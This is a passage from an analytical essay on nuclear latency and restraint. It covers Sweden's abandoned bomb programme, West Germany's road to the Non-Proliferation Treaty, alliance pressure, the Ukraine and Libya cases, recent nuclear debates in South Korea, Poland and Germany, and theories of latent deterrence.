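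Many FOA researchers turned to disarmament, as the hopeful argument predicts, and expertise from the weapons project came to support a policy that depended on Sweden not having nuclear weapons. FOA's research programme for 1972 listed technical support for Swedish disarmament diplomacy among its goals. In the 1990s FOA helped to install a station in eastern Russia that monitors airborne radioactivity.

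General knowledge does not decay in this way. Between 1963 and 1965 the military cut its estimate of the time needed for a bomb from seven years to five and a half, mainly because nuclear science was advancing everywhere. Scientists elsewhere have kept adding to that knowledge, and Sweden still has the old drawings. But Sweden lost plants, material and a working team, including skills that people learn only by practice. South Africa's case is a more direct test of that loss.

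The decay was hard to see from outside. In 1977, five years after FOA closed its plutonium laboratory, Wohlstetter's team still estimated that Sweden could build a weapon within a year. Sweden had no reprocessing plant, so the estimate must have rested on its access to material by other means or on generous assumptions about its industry. The decay at FOA would not have reassured a neighbour who relied on this estimate.

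Sweden later tried to provide that reassurance itself. In 1998 it signed the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access and requires states to declare future plans. The protocol does not require an account of past work, but the Swedish nuclear inspectorate, SKI, commissioned Jonter's history and submitted it to the IAEA, later adding his study of civilian and military cooperation. SKI wanted to show that weapons work had ended, so it had an interest in the findings. Still, Jonter rejected the official conclusion that FOA had never broken its limits, which he would probably not have done if he were writing to please SKI.

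### Theories of why states stop

Etel Solingen, a political scientist, argues in *Nuclear Logics* (2007) that whether a state seeks the bomb depends on how its governing coalition hopes to stay in power. Leaders whose supporters depend on trade, foreign investment and imported technology avoid the bomb because it would put these at risk. Leaders who rely on protected industries and self-sufficiency have less to lose.

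Solingen's theory fits the reactor history well. The heavy-water line aimed at national self-sufficiency, and Sweden dropped it when imported fuel became cheaper and came with useful cooperation. But Sweden was a trading country throughout, and the same prime minister led it through both the pursuit of the bomb and the retreat from it. The Conservatives, the party closest to business, were also the keenest on nuclear weapons. The theory is therefore better at explaining why the retreat suited Sweden's economy than at explaining its timing.

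Jacques Hymans, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), explains nuclear decisions mainly through individual leaders. He argues that the consequences of going nuclear are so uncertain that few leaders will do so. Those who do tend to see their nation as locked in opposition to a foreign enemy and as at least that enemy's equal. Most leaders see their country differently, so they hold back even when their scientists are ready.

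Erlander fits the second half of this argument, since he allowed almost every preparation for a bomb but never decided to build one. However, he began as a supporter of the bomb, and Hymans's theory has trouble explaining why he changed his mind in office, because it treats a leader's idea of the nation as fairly stable. Erlander had studied physics at university, and he credited years of reading and discussion for his final position. Jonter agrees that the leader mattered and finds it hard to imagine the reversal without Erlander, but he emphasizes Erlander's skill in delaying a decision until his party and the public had changed their views.

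Maria Rost Rublee's *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) gives more weight to the international climate. She argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the diplomacy around it changed what governments thought a respectable state should do. Some governments were persuaded that nuclear weapons were wrong or useless, while others went along for the sake of their standing.

Rublee's best evidence in Sweden comes from the military. The study group of 1962 recommended nuclear weapons, but said that if international agreements banned them, Sweden should stop all preparations and destroy the plants. Few people had a stronger interest in the bomb than this group, yet it accepted that an international rule would settle the matter. The timing supports Rublee less well, because Sweden had practically abandoned the plans two years before there was a treaty to sign. Sweden had also done much to create the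 norm, which was therefore partly a result of its change of course as well as a cause. Undén proposed a halt to nuclear tests in 1957, Sweden joined the disarmament talks in Geneva in 1962, and Jonter's later work stresses how much political effort the government put into the legal framework against proliferation.

Norms better explain what came afterwards. The political scientist Stefan Lindström suggested in 2000 that Swedish researchers had neglected the FOA archives because Sweden's role as a disarmament negotiator made it awkward to recall that the Social Democrats had once supported the bomb. If so, Sweden's new self-image was strong enough to make people forget the old policy.

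### Whether any of this binds a later government

Each theory gives a reason why Sweden stopped, and each reason could cease to apply. Trade partners might come to tolerate a Swedish bomb, voters might elect a different kind of leader, or other states might abandon the norm. Jonter concedes in his 2001 history that Sweden could still choose to build nuclear weapons if the threat were grave enough, though he adds that nobody can prove or disprove this.

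Sweden's recent debate is a partial test of the view that a hedge can turn into renunciation. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Sweden gave up two centuries of staying out of alliances and joined NATO in 2024. In March 2025 the liberal newspaper Dagens Nyheter asked in an editorial whether the country needed a nuclear deterrent of its own, perhaps with its Nordic neighbours. The Spectator's *Why Sweden needs the bomb* (2025) compared this to the Guardian calling for more British warheads. In January 2026 Dagens Nyheter published "No one wants to discuss Swedish nuclear weapons – but we must". According to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, the article cited American unpredictability and the risk of political change in France and Britain. It argued that Sweden should lead the discussion, partly because of its experience with its own weapons programme, the hedge it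 had given up almost sixty years earlier.

The self-image was therefore less durable than the hopeful argument requires. Sweden's leading liberal paper reopened the question within a few years of a serious threat, even though Sweden had just gained new allies. But this was only an editorial, and the government has taken a different course. The prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, confirmed in January 2026 that Sweden was talking to France and Britain about nuclear cooperation (Breaking Defense, 2026). In November, Rafale jets from France's nuclear forces trained with Swedish Gripens in northern Sweden, without nuclear weapons, according to Defence24's *Sweden exercises with French nuclear forces. Who is next?*. Nya Tider's *Sverige öppnar för kärnvapensamarbete med Frankrike* reports that the defence minister, Pål Jonson, has ruled out Swedish weapons. Nya Tider is a radical-right weekly that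 would have little reason to play down interest in a bomb.

This is what one would expect if the option had decayed. Wennstrom thinks Sweden could still draw on its expertise, its uranium and the old blueprints, but names the lack of enrichment or reprocessing plants as the main obstacle. In 1961 Swedish military planners thought a reprocessing plant would take four years to build. A modern state in a hurry might build a small one faster, but it would have to start from nothing and, as a treaty member, either declare the work or hide it. One would also expect Sweden to act this way if its government just found it easier to rely on French and American protection than to build a bomb. Only the loss of that protection would show which explanation is right, and Sweden has not faced it.

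Sweden's civilian nuclear programme is moving the other way. The four parties of Kristersson's new coalition agreed in November 2026 to keep a strong focus on nuclear power (Cunnane, 2026, *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus*). More reactors would bring more engineers and more used fuel. Sweden would still need a reprocessing plant to make weapons from that fuel, so a decision to build one would be a far more useful warning to neighbours than a newspaper debate.

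Sweden's rule against stationing other countries' nuclear weapons on its soil is easier to reverse, because Sweden would not have to build a plant first. CSIS's *Nordic Nukes* describes the rule as an executive choice without the force of law. Kristersson restated in February 2026 that it applies in peacetime but said war could change the situation, according to AFP's *Sweden's PM rules out hosting French nuclear arms in peacetime* (2026). In August the Russian ambassador in Stockholm said Moscow would take into account the possibility of nuclear weapons in Sweden, the state outlet Sputnik reported in *Russia to Factor Possible Nuclear Weapons on Swedish Soil* (2026). He was talking about weapons deployed in Sweden, which an ally could fly in within hours, and the decay of Sweden's own programme gives Russia no assurance about those.

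## West Germany and the view that allies hold restraint in place

Swedish officers counted on American protection that, as far as historians have found, nobody had promised them. West Germany had a written promise of that protection from 1955, when it joined NATO, and it hosted American troops and nuclear weapons. It still avoided fully renouncing the bomb for fifteen years. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1969, ratified it in 1975, and kept the ability to enrich uranium.

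Most American accounts credit the United States with West Germany's nuclear restraint. They support the view that a neighbour judging whether a latent state will stay unarmed should look at the state's protector and pay little attention to the state's own promises. On this view, an ally with troops in the country removes most of the reason to want a bomb. The ally can also easily notice an attempt to build one, because its officers work beside the host's officers every day. And it can punish the attempt by withdrawing protection before the new weapons are ready, when the state would be most exposed.

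On this view, restraint does not depend on the government's sincerity, because a new chancellor can cancel his predecessor's promise but still inherits the same dependence on the ally. The view therefore offers a way around the commitment problem. But the argument works only if the ally stays, objects to the bomb and has no easy substitute, and in West Germany each of these conditions was in doubt at some point.

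### The 1954 declaration

In October 1954 Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, declared that his country would not make atomic, biological or chemical weapons. The declaration was part of the agreements that ended the occupation and allowed West Germany to join NATO. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told parliament that nobody had pressed Adenauer and that it was "a voluntary act" (Hansard, 1954). The declaration was voluntary in a limited sense, because West Germany received its sovereignty in the same bargain.

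The pledge was narrower than people often remember. In the *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954), West Germany undertook "not to manufacture in its territory" any atomic weapons. An annex counts parts and materials made specially for a weapon as weapons, but exempts anything used for civilian purposes or research. West Germany could therefore build reactors and enrichment plants, accept weapons from an ally, or help make them in another country. The online archive German History in Documents and Images reproduces the protocol. Its introduction overstates the pledge by saying that the country renounced the development, production and use of atomic weapons.

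Within those limits the pledge was firm. The protocol set out a procedure for West Germany to ask its partners to relax the bans on missiles, large warships and strategic bombers, but none for atomic weapons. Verification was limited, although Euratom inspectors did cover West Germany's civilian nuclear material. The partners had created an agency to verify the pledge, but in December 1968 a British minister told parliament that it was not carrying out controls on atomic weapons (Hansard, 1968).

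Adenauer also thought the pledge was conditional. When President John F. Kennedy asked him in November 1961 whether he would keep it, Adenauer said yes, but added that it was legally binding only as long as "circumstances remain unchanged". He claimed that John Foster Dulles, a former American secretary of state, had agreed with this reading. An American study in 1962 could not confirm the claim. Kennedy wrote to the British prime minister that Adenauer did not want a German bomb, though one of Kennedy's advisers later recalled that the president had private doubts.

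### A joint project and a shared force

West Germany came closest to getting its own nuclear weapons through a joint project with France and Italy. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018), a study of American alliances and the spread of nuclear weapons, traces the project to a July 1956 New York Times report that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to cut the American army by a third. President Dwight Eisenhower's defence policy relied on nuclear weapons in place of large armies. The report was unsubstantiated, but Adenauer took it very seriously. He wrote to Dulles that Europe was losing confidence in the United States, and in another letter that autumn he predicted American troops would leave Germany within three or four years. In October he made Franz Josef Strauss, his minister for atomic affairs, minister of defence.

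In Lanoszka's account, Adenauer turned towards the bomb because he might lose the United States as an ally. Lanoszka thinks it unlikely that Adenauer was reacting to the Soviet Union alone, because its relations with West Germany were improving at the time. The two countries had restored diplomatic ties in 1955, and Moscow was reducing its forces.

France offered to develop warheads jointly, and by December 1957 the three governments had quietly begun. The work would take place outside West Germany, so it would not break the letter of the 1954 pledge. The historian Wolfgang Krieger thinks the project might have led to a European nuclear force under French leadership (Krieger 1995, in *The Germans and the Nuclear Question*). Charles de Gaulle returned to power in France and ended the project in June 1958.

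This episode does not fit well with the view that allies hold restraint in place. The United States knew that the three governments were working together, but it was unsure how far the work involved nuclear weapons, and it did not stop the project. De Gaulle ended it for French reasons after he returned to power. If he had stayed in retirement, West Germany might have shared in a nuclear force while a quarter of a million American soldiers were stationed there.

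The United States then tried to satisfy West Germany by sharing control of nuclear weapons. Under the proposed Multilateral Force, several NATO members would jointly own and crew a fleet armed with American nuclear missiles. Kennedy's government hoped a share in this force would give West Germany less reason to want its own nuclear weapons. Even de Gaulle, who would not join the force, at first thought West Germany should join for this reason.

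Britain and France would not support the plan and the smaller allies lost interest, leaving West Germany as its only real supporter. Poland and East Germany saw it as a way for West Germany to get nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union came to agree and rejected any non-proliferation treaty that allowed this kind of nuclear sharing. By early 1965 President Lyndon Johnson had quietly given up on the force. NATO replaced it with the Nuclear Planning Group, where allies without nuclear weapons could discuss nuclear strategy but not decide it.

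The American alliance was supposed to reassure Warsaw and Moscow about West Germany, but the American plan for managing West Germany alarmed them. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev began the Berlin crisis of 1958 because he feared that West Germany would gain access to nuclear weapons. Others doubt that he had so clear a purpose. Krieger cites the Russian historian Vladislav Zubok, who found Khrushchev's ultimatum over Berlin to be "ninety percent improvisation". Either way, an ally can reassure a state's neighbours only if they believe that the ally itself wants the state to remain without nuclear weapons. The Soviet government had reason to question this in the late 1950s, when the United States was offering its allies a share in its nuclear weapons.

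### Signing the treaty

Once the United States had dropped the shared force, it could negotiate the NPT with the Soviet Union, and West German conservatives were furious. They called the treaty a "superpower diktat" and "a Versailles of cosmic dimension". Hostility extended beyond the right-wing figures people usually blame. *Bonn und die Bombe*, Kuentzel's German study first published in 1992, found a barrage of opposition between 1961 and 1969 and stresses that Strauss was far from alone.

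Their objections were partly practical. West Germany had one of the most advanced nuclear industries in the world, and officials feared that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would learn its secrets. They also expected further Western troop withdrawals and worried that the Soviet Union would use its nuclear weapons to blackmail a country that had promised never to have any. Alois Mertes, a diplomat who later became a conservative politician, thought the treaty would fix Germany in a position inferior to Britain and France while American protection weakened.

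West Germany obtained several concessions. Euratom inspectors, who came from Western European countries, would carry out the checks. The treaty would run for twenty-five years instead of indefinitely. The United States declared that a future federal European state could have nuclear weapons if Britain or France belonged to it.

The concessions were not enough for Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger, a Christian Democrat who governed in coalition with the Social Democrats. Strauss, by then finance minister, threatened to resign and bring down the government if it signed the NPT. The foreign minister, the Social Democrat Willy Brandt, wanted better relations with Eastern Europe, a policy known as Ostpolitik. The Soviet bloc would take this policy seriously only if West Germany recognised the border between East Germany and Poland, stopped shunning governments that recognised East Germany, and joined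 the NPT. Brandt became chancellor in October 1969, in a coalition without the Christian Democrats, and West Germany signed the treaty on 28 November.

West Germany did not ratify the treaty until 1975, and it kept its plants in the meantime. In March 1970, four months after signing, it agreed with Britain and the Netherlands to develop gas centrifuges together, and the three countries set up the enrichment company Urenco to run them. By 1976 West Germany had seven power reactors in operation and twelve under construction. It could reprocess fuel as well as enrich it, and it had dismayed the United States by selling sensitive nuclear technology to Brazil. George Quester had estimated in 1970 that within several years West Germany's power stations would be able to produce enough plutonium for 200 bombs a year.

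The NPT allowed all of this. West Germany had hedged through diplomacy, by refusing to close off the option on paper. It then renounced nuclear weapons but kept the means to make them, much as Japan did at about the same time. One difference was that Urenco belonged to three countries. A West German government that wanted to use its centrifuges for a weapon would have had to defy Britain and the Netherlands, which gave outsiders some assurance that a purely national plant could not.

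### Whether American threats were decisive

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, makes the most direct case that the United States forced West Germany to stop pursuing nuclear weapons. He argues that a protected state can never be certain its protector will stay, so if it feels threatened, it will want a bomb of its own as insurance, even with the guarantee. Protection alone will not stop it. The protector must also threaten to leave if the ally continues and promise to stay if the ally stops. The threat works to the extent that the ally depends on the protector for its defence.

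This explains why some states explored or pursued nuclear weapons despite American protection, which is hard to account for if guarantees work by reassurance alone. *Article Review 50*, Miller's (2016) generally admiring assessment of Gerzhoy's work, repeats Gerzhoy's count that twelve of the twenty-seven states under American protection did so during the Cold War. Several of them, including South Korea and West Germany, were hosting large American garrisons at the time. Britain and France built nuclear arsenals.

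Gerzhoy's key evidence is a February 1968 conversation between Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, and Rainer Barzel, a leading Christian Democrat whom Kiesinger had sent to Washington. Rostow told Barzel that if West Germany refused the treaty and built its own weapons, it would "tear apart the Alliance" and might well be destroyed afterward. Gerzhoy argues that after this conversation, West German leaders could not withstand the pressure to sign.

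Lanoszka doubts that the conversation mattered much. West Germany had already decided against an independent arsenal, so Rostow was threatening to punish something it did not plan to do. Barzel left the threat out of the memorandum he wrote for Kiesinger, and Kiesinger never signed the treaty. By then, Johnson's government had chosen persuasion over pressure. When progress came under Richard Nixon, an American document attributed it to an "absence of pressure", which had calmed emotions in West Germany.

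He also points to a dispute over money, in which the United States did use its troops as a threat. The foreign exchange cost of American forces in West Germany rose from 345 million dollars in 1956 to 749 million in 1962, and Washington wanted West Germany to offset this by buying American weapons. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told his West German counterpart that the United States could not bear the cost without such payments. Ludwig Erhard, the chancellor from 1963 to 1966, promised to pay in full, but in the first year of the 1964 agreement his government paid 267 million dollars out of 1.14 billion.

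The comparison is useful because both threats had the same flaw. American leaders could not withdraw from Germany without inviting Soviet pressure and reviving West German interest in the bomb, and everyone involved knew it. If the threat could not get West Germany to make its payments, it was unlikely to have settled the country's nuclear policy by itself. But the comparison is unfair to Gerzhoy in one respect, because West Germany could haggle over payments for years at little risk, whereas an attempt to build a bomb would have given the United States a much stronger reason to carry out its threat.

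West Germany may also have had little nuclear ambition for its allies to restrain. Krieger maintains that it "never aimed at and never could have aimed at an independent nuclear arsenal", and that its only real prospect was a share in weapons that the rest of NATO agreed to. Its fierce resistance to the NPT is compatible with this view, because a government can resent a treaty that bars it from something it does not intend to do. Lanoszka reaches a similar conclusion about intentions, but adds that West Germany left enough doubt, deliberately or not, to worry both superpowers. In a telegram, for example, the American embassy reported no deliberate intention to build nuclear weapons, but advised Washington to assume that any responsible German leader would keep the possibility in mind.

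The best evidence for the view that allies hold restraint in place is what West German leaders said to one another. Brandt warned that if the country stayed outside the treaty, nobody would be prepared to defend it. In 1968 his adviser Egon Bahr asked whether West Germany could act alone against its allies, and thought the only possible answer was no. Kiesinger, who disliked the treaty, admitted that "there is of course nothing you can do against a superpower". Lanoszka quotes all three and accepts that the alliance limited West German policy, though he describes the pressure as diffuse.

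He may concede more than he intends, because if every serious West German politician could see for himself how isolation would hurt the country, the United States did not need to threaten anyone. The alliance meant that West Germany was always likely to sign the treaty eventually, and it signed in 1969 because of Brandt's election and his hopes for Eastern Europe. The alliance's influence could have given an outsider some reassurance in 1968, despite the angry speeches. But that reassurance depended on an unusual agreement between the American and Soviet governments, which both wanted West Germany to remain without nuclear weapons and were prepared to bargain with each other to ensure it.

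### When the protector may leave

The United States was a reluctant protector even in Europe. *Stuck Onshore* (2024), a study of American policy in the first decade of the Cold War, describes how successive American governments tried and failed to bring their troops home from Western Europe. They hoped to build up France and West Germany until they could balance the Soviet Union on their own. Adenauer's fear of abandonment in 1956 was therefore reasonable given what American governments wanted, although the United States stayed.

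Lanoszka thinks that allies judge a guarantee more by the soldiers committed to it than by doctrine or even by the nuclear weapons stationed on their territory. South Korea is his example of what happens when the soldiers seem about to leave. Between 1974 and 1976 the United States pressed it to give up a weapons programme and ratify the NPT. Jimmy Carter took office in 1977 with a plan to withdraw all American ground troops. That year a South Korean scientist told the American ambassador that one way to prevent a weapons effort would be to give his country the same nuclear protection as Japan. The ambassador was baffled, because South Korea already had a defence treaty and American nuclear weapons on its territory. Carter eventually dropped the withdrawal, but South Korea's breaches of safeguards continued into the early 1980s. Lanoszka concludes that it is easier to prevent an ally's interest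 in nuclear weapons than to end it.

People who think no promise of protection is safe usually cite Ukraine and Libya. Neither country had an ally that had promised to defend it. Their cases show what can happen to a state that gives up nuclear weapons or a weapons program without such a promise, but they don't test a guarantee like West Germany's.

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads and a larger number of short-range ones were in Ukraine. This was the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world, but it was never fully Ukraine's, since Moscow kept the codes needed to launch the missiles. Ukraine had uranium mines, many trained physicists and a factory that built long-range missiles, but no plants to make fissile material and nowhere to produce or service warheads. Given time, its engineers might have gained control of some of the warheads, but they would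 have had to do so against the wishes of both Russia and the United States, and the warheads would have needed maintenance.

In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to go to the United Nations Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. In return Ukraine joined the NPT, and the last warheads left for Russia in 1996. American negotiators had insisted on the word "assurances", because a "guarantee" would have implied an obligation to fight, as in NATO.

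Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and sent weapons, which was more than the Budapest Memorandum required of them. Ukraine's safety had depended on the restraint of Russia, the state most likely to attack it, and Russia later became strong and willing enough to break its promise. The breach has nonetheless damaged confidence in promises generally. In October 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or an alliance such as NATO, and then explained that it was choosing the alliance. Akiyama (2026) argues in *East Asia's Nuclear Drift* that Russian nuclear threats during the war taught American allies that such threats can shape a conflict without anyone firing a nuclear weapon, and that formal commitments may therefore not be enough.

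Libya gave up much less. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi's government announced it would end its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, after secret talks with Britain and the United States and after the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts. It had bought equipment and a weapon design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. But it had assembled only a few centrifuges and enriched no useful amount of uranium, and much of the equipment was still in crates. Libya was years from a weapon and lacked much of the industry and many of the engineers needed to build one.

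In return Libya received an end to sanctions and normal relations with the West, but no promise of protection. In 2011 Gaddafi threatened to crush an uprising, NATO aircraft intervened under a Security Council resolution, and rebels killed him that October. During the bombing, North Korea's foreign ministry said the disarmament deal had been a way to make Libya defenceless before attacking it. There is little reason to think that Gaddafi could have had a bomb by 2011 if he had kept his programme, since decades of effort had produced almost nothing. Other governments have still drawn a lesson from the case, because two of the countries that had praised him for disarming helped to overthrow him eight years later, and nothing in the deal prevented them.

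### South Korea, Poland and Germany since 2025

Doubts about American protection, which widened Japan's debate, have also grown in South Korea, Poland and Germany. So far they have raised public and political interest in nuclear weapons much more than they have led to hedging.

Kühn and Volpe (2017), in *Keine Atombombe, Bitte*, described how fears of American withdrawal after Trump's first election had revived the idea of a European nuclear force, and argued against a German bomb. The debate over a German bomb returned with more force in January 2026, when there were public calls for Germany to have tactical nuclear weapons. Payne (2026), in *German Nuclear Independence From Washington?*, lists the threat from Russia and the strength of the American commitment among the conditions that could move Germany towards nuclear weapons of its own. In another piece that spring, Payne (2026) doubted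 that Germany would leave the NPT under present conditions, and cited a February news report that most Germans opposed having their own nuclear weapons.

Just before the election of February 2025, Friedrich Merz said that Germany should ask Britain and France whether their nuclear weapons could also protect it. A year later, as chancellor, he announced that he had begun confidential talks with France and said that Germany would keep to its legal obligations. The talks break with a long habit of avoidance. Badalassi and Gloriant, who have written on French and German nuclear policy, describe nuclear questions as a taboo between Bonn and Paris from the mid-1960s, when France left NATO's integrated command.

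Germany also has less to hedge with than West Germany had in 1975. It closed its last power reactors in 2023 and has no reprocessing plant. The Urenco plant at Gronau still enriches uranium, but its British and Dutch partners would be an obstacle to a weapons programme there, as before.

Polish leaders have asked for more than German ones, though Poland has fewer technical means. In March 2025 Donald Tusk, the prime minister, told parliament that Poland should pursue the most modern capabilities, including ones related to nuclear weapons. President Andrzej Duda asked the United States that month to station nuclear weapons in Poland. Poland has neither enrichment nor reprocessing, and its first nuclear power station is still years away, so building its own bomb would take a very long time. The practical question is whether Poland can join the arrangement under which some NATO allies would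 deliver American nuclear weapons in wartime. The political scientist Catherine Kelleher thought it might, in her foreword to Kühn's *Germany and Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century* (2024). She also doubted that the United States would ever leave Europe, though she described its commitment as a balancing act rather than the duty it had once been.

Public support for a national bomb is strongest in South Korea. In *Why U.S. Allies in Asia Are Chasing Nuclear Energy*, Kurlantzick reports that about 76 per cent of respondents wanted one in an April 2025 Asan Institute poll, the highest share the institute had recorded. Fewer than half believed that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them after a North Korean nuclear attack. But experts told Kurlantzick that support falls significantly when pollsters say that a bomb would end the alliance. The alliance view predicts this drop,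 since people who wanted a bomb regardless of the United States would not change their answer. According to the CSIS survey, elites are also far more cautious than the public.

South Korean governments have taken different positions on nuclear weapons. President Yoon Suk-yeol said in 2023 that the country might need its own, while his successor, Lee Jae-myung, has said it will keep to the NPT. Meanwhile, the American guarantee has become less steady. In August 2026 Trump called North Korea "unthreatening and respectful" and ordered his defence secretary to scale back joint exercises, according to *The Goldilocks Fallacy* (Sohn and Lee, 2026). Three weeks earlier Vipin Narang, the scholar of hedging, who had served in the Pentagon, told a symposium in South Korea that a national bomb would bring long-term pain and risk. He recommended stronger American protection, with nuclear missiles on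 submarines that only Americans would control. Sohn and Lee object that this would give South Korea a smaller role than some European allies have. If Lanoszka is right about the importance of soldiers, smaller exercises will matter less to South Korea than a large cut in the American garrison would, and its neighbours should watch for such a cut.

South Korea's wish to enrich uranium is the nearest thing to hedging, though its agreements with the United States have long prevented enrichment. Kurlantzick writes that in late 2025 Washington agreed to let South Korea enrich up to 20 per cent for civilian use. The joint statement that November was more cautious, and promised support for a process that would lead to enrichment and reprocessing. South Korea has an energy reason to enrich, which became stronger when the 2026 war with Iran disrupted oil and gas supplies. Whatever the motive, enrichment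 would also shorten its path to a bomb.

The alliance reassures outsiders less if the United States consents to its allies' nuclear plans. Kurlantzick notes that Trump has at times suggested he might not stand in the way if allies in the region wanted nuclear weapons, and that South Korea would then be less likely to face sanctions. Beijing has already warned Seoul of consequences over the enrichment plan, and North Korea's state news agency said that the United States was helping South Korea to become a "quasi-nuclear weapons state".

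## The view that an unused capability can itself deter and reassure

North Korea used the phrase "quasi-nuclear weapons state" as an accusation, but some governments have wanted others to see them in roughly that way. In March 1977 General Ivan Kukoč, a senior Yugoslav commander, announced that his country's industry could meet the needs of its armed forces and that an attack on Yugoslavia would lead it to build nuclear weapons. He said that whether it began to make an atomic bomb "depends least of all on Yugoslavia". The country had research reactors and a small reprocessing plant near Belgrade, but a bomb was still a distant prospect. Kukoč was making an offer as well as a threat, because he implied that Yugoslavia would not build nuclear weapons if others left it in peace.

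Latent deterrence depends on an offer to stay unarmed if left alone. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that every threat contains a promise. A man who threatens to shoot if you take one more step will stop you only if you believe he will hold his fire when you stand still. A threat to arm works the same way. If a state's rivals think it will build the bomb whatever they do, they gain nothing by leaving it alone and may attack before the bomb is ready. The state can also carry out the threat only once. A government that benefits from latency therefore has a selfish reason to stay unarmed, and to let others check that it is unarmed.

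If this is right, the kind of plants that make critics suspicious of Japan also give a latent state its reason for restraint. The argument does not depend on ministers being sincere or an ally being loyal, and a new government would have the same incentive.

However, a government that is secretly building a bomb also wants to look restrained. Restraint also assures neighbours only that the state will probably stay unarmed as long as nobody provokes it, and the state itself decides what counts as a provocation.

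### Three ways to use a weapon that does not exist

Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, has developed the theory most fully. He distinguishes three mechanisms in "The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence", a chapter of his 2024 book *Influence Without Arms*.

In deterrence by proliferation, a state threatens to punish a rival by acquiring nuclear weapons, not necessarily by using them. The rival would be worse off because it could no longer use force against the state so freely, it would have to live with the risk of accidents, and its leaders would take the blame at home. Governments often make such threats to stop a rival from arming. In 1961 Gamal Abdel Nasser said that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. Israel built them anyway, probably by 1967, but Egypt never did.

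In deterrence by delayed attack, a state threatens to build a bomb after a war has begun and then use it. Fuhrmann thinks this is plausible because governments seldom consider nuclear weapons at the start of a war. American combat troops had been in Vietnam for about four years before President Richard Nixon ordered a nuclear alert in October 1969, and a latent state could use an interval like that to build a weapon. A nuclear attack would be so terrible that a rival may take the threat seriously even if it is unlikely to be carried out.

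In deterrence by doubt, a state without a bomb lets others suspect that it already has one. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Saddam Hussein might have a nuclear device to use on the advancing troops. Iraq did not have one, although it had started a crash programme after invading Kuwait and hoped to finish a weapon by April. The coalition still attacked in February and freed Kuwait within four days.

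Visible restraint is essential to deterrence by proliferation, because threatening to build a bomb if attacked won't deter a rival who expects the bomb anyway. It matters less to deterrence by delayed attack, since few people expect a country to launch a nuclear strike without provocation. But it undermines deterrence by doubt. A state that opens its plants to inspectors and stays away from weapons work convinces others that it has no bomb, so a rival may conclude that attacking now is safe.

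A state that wants its latency to reassure others therefore has to give up the advantages of ambiguity. Of the three forms of deterrence, only deterrence by proliferation gives a government a strong reason to be open, and it also makes the mildest threat. A government that wants to frighten its enemies as much as possible will be tempted to hide what it is doing, which is the worst outcome for neighbours who want to know.

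### Delay, cost and the danger of provoking an attack

Deterrence usually depends on quick punishment, and a state with only a latent nuclear capability cannot retaliate quickly. A rival has to think several steps ahead to see the danger, and Michael Quinlan, a British defence official and strategist, wrote in 2007 that it would be imprudent to count on such foresight around the world. A rival may also expect to escape punishment by winning before the state can build a bomb. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month in 1939, and probably no state without nuclear weapons today could build one that fast. Leaders also discount distant costs, and a president who provokes a country into arming may be out of office by the time it has a weapon.

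Fuhrmann's remedy is an enrichment or reprocessing plant that the state's rivals know about. Countries have taken about six years on average to demonstrate one of these technologies, and ten to produce significant amounts of fissile material. Of eighteen countries that tried to develop centrifuges, only seven succeeded. A state with a working plant is many years ahead, so its rivals have less time to stop it from building a bomb.

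He thinks a government also sends a message by acquiring an enrichment or reprocessing plant. In the early 1980s Belgium could probably have built a bomb about as quickly as Argentina, but Belgium had closed its reprocessing plant in 1974, while Argentina was working on enrichment. Other governments worried about Argentina and hardly thought about Belgium. The message is believable because a government takes serious risks to send it. When South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s, the American ambassador wanted to warn it that its whole relationship with the United States was at stake.

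This remedy is hard to reconcile with the claim that latency reassures. The plant deters because it shows that the state is serious about keeping the option open, which will worry neighbours who want the state to renounce that option. Belgium gave its neighbours better assurance, but this left it without a latent deterrent.

Building a bomb would also hurt the state that threatens to do so. It may face sanctions and lose allies, and it would be very unlikely to give the bomb up later. So a rival may dismiss the threat as a bluff unless the stakes are high. In 2006 Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace and Japan sent up fighters, but nobody would have believed that Japan might build a bomb over this. The threat would be more believable if a rival tried to conquer the country or overthrow its government.

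During the Falklands War in 1982, American officials concluded that a humiliating defeat by Britain would virtually guarantee that Argentina developed a nuclear capability. Britain fought on and won, and Argentina never built a bomb. The officials believed the danger was real, as the theory requires, but their belief did not change what Britain did. The case also suggests that outsiders can overestimate how readily a defeated country will turn to nuclear weapons.

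The most serious difficulty is that latency can provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking an adversary's nuclear plants. The commitment problem may also lead a rival to start a war over something else, such as a border.

Fuhrmann thinks that sensitive nuclear plants offer some protection against attack, because a state that has them usually has many sites. Brazil's nine fuel-cycle facilities and its reactors are spread over four of the country's states. Syria had a single known site in 2007, and Israel was confident that destroying it would be enough. People who know how to build the plants can also rebuild them within a few years. However, a state that attackers cannot disarm is harder for its neighbours to restrain, so this protection may alarm them.

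The main remedy for instability is visible restraint. A state can join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, comply with it, and avoid work that has no civilian use, such as designing explosives or preparing a test site. Restraint gives a rival less reason to strike, but it cannot help if the rival is arming against someone else. South Korea could not have stopped North Korea's first test in 2006 by promising to stay unarmed, because the North was more worried about the United States.

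### Virtual arsenals and the race to rearm

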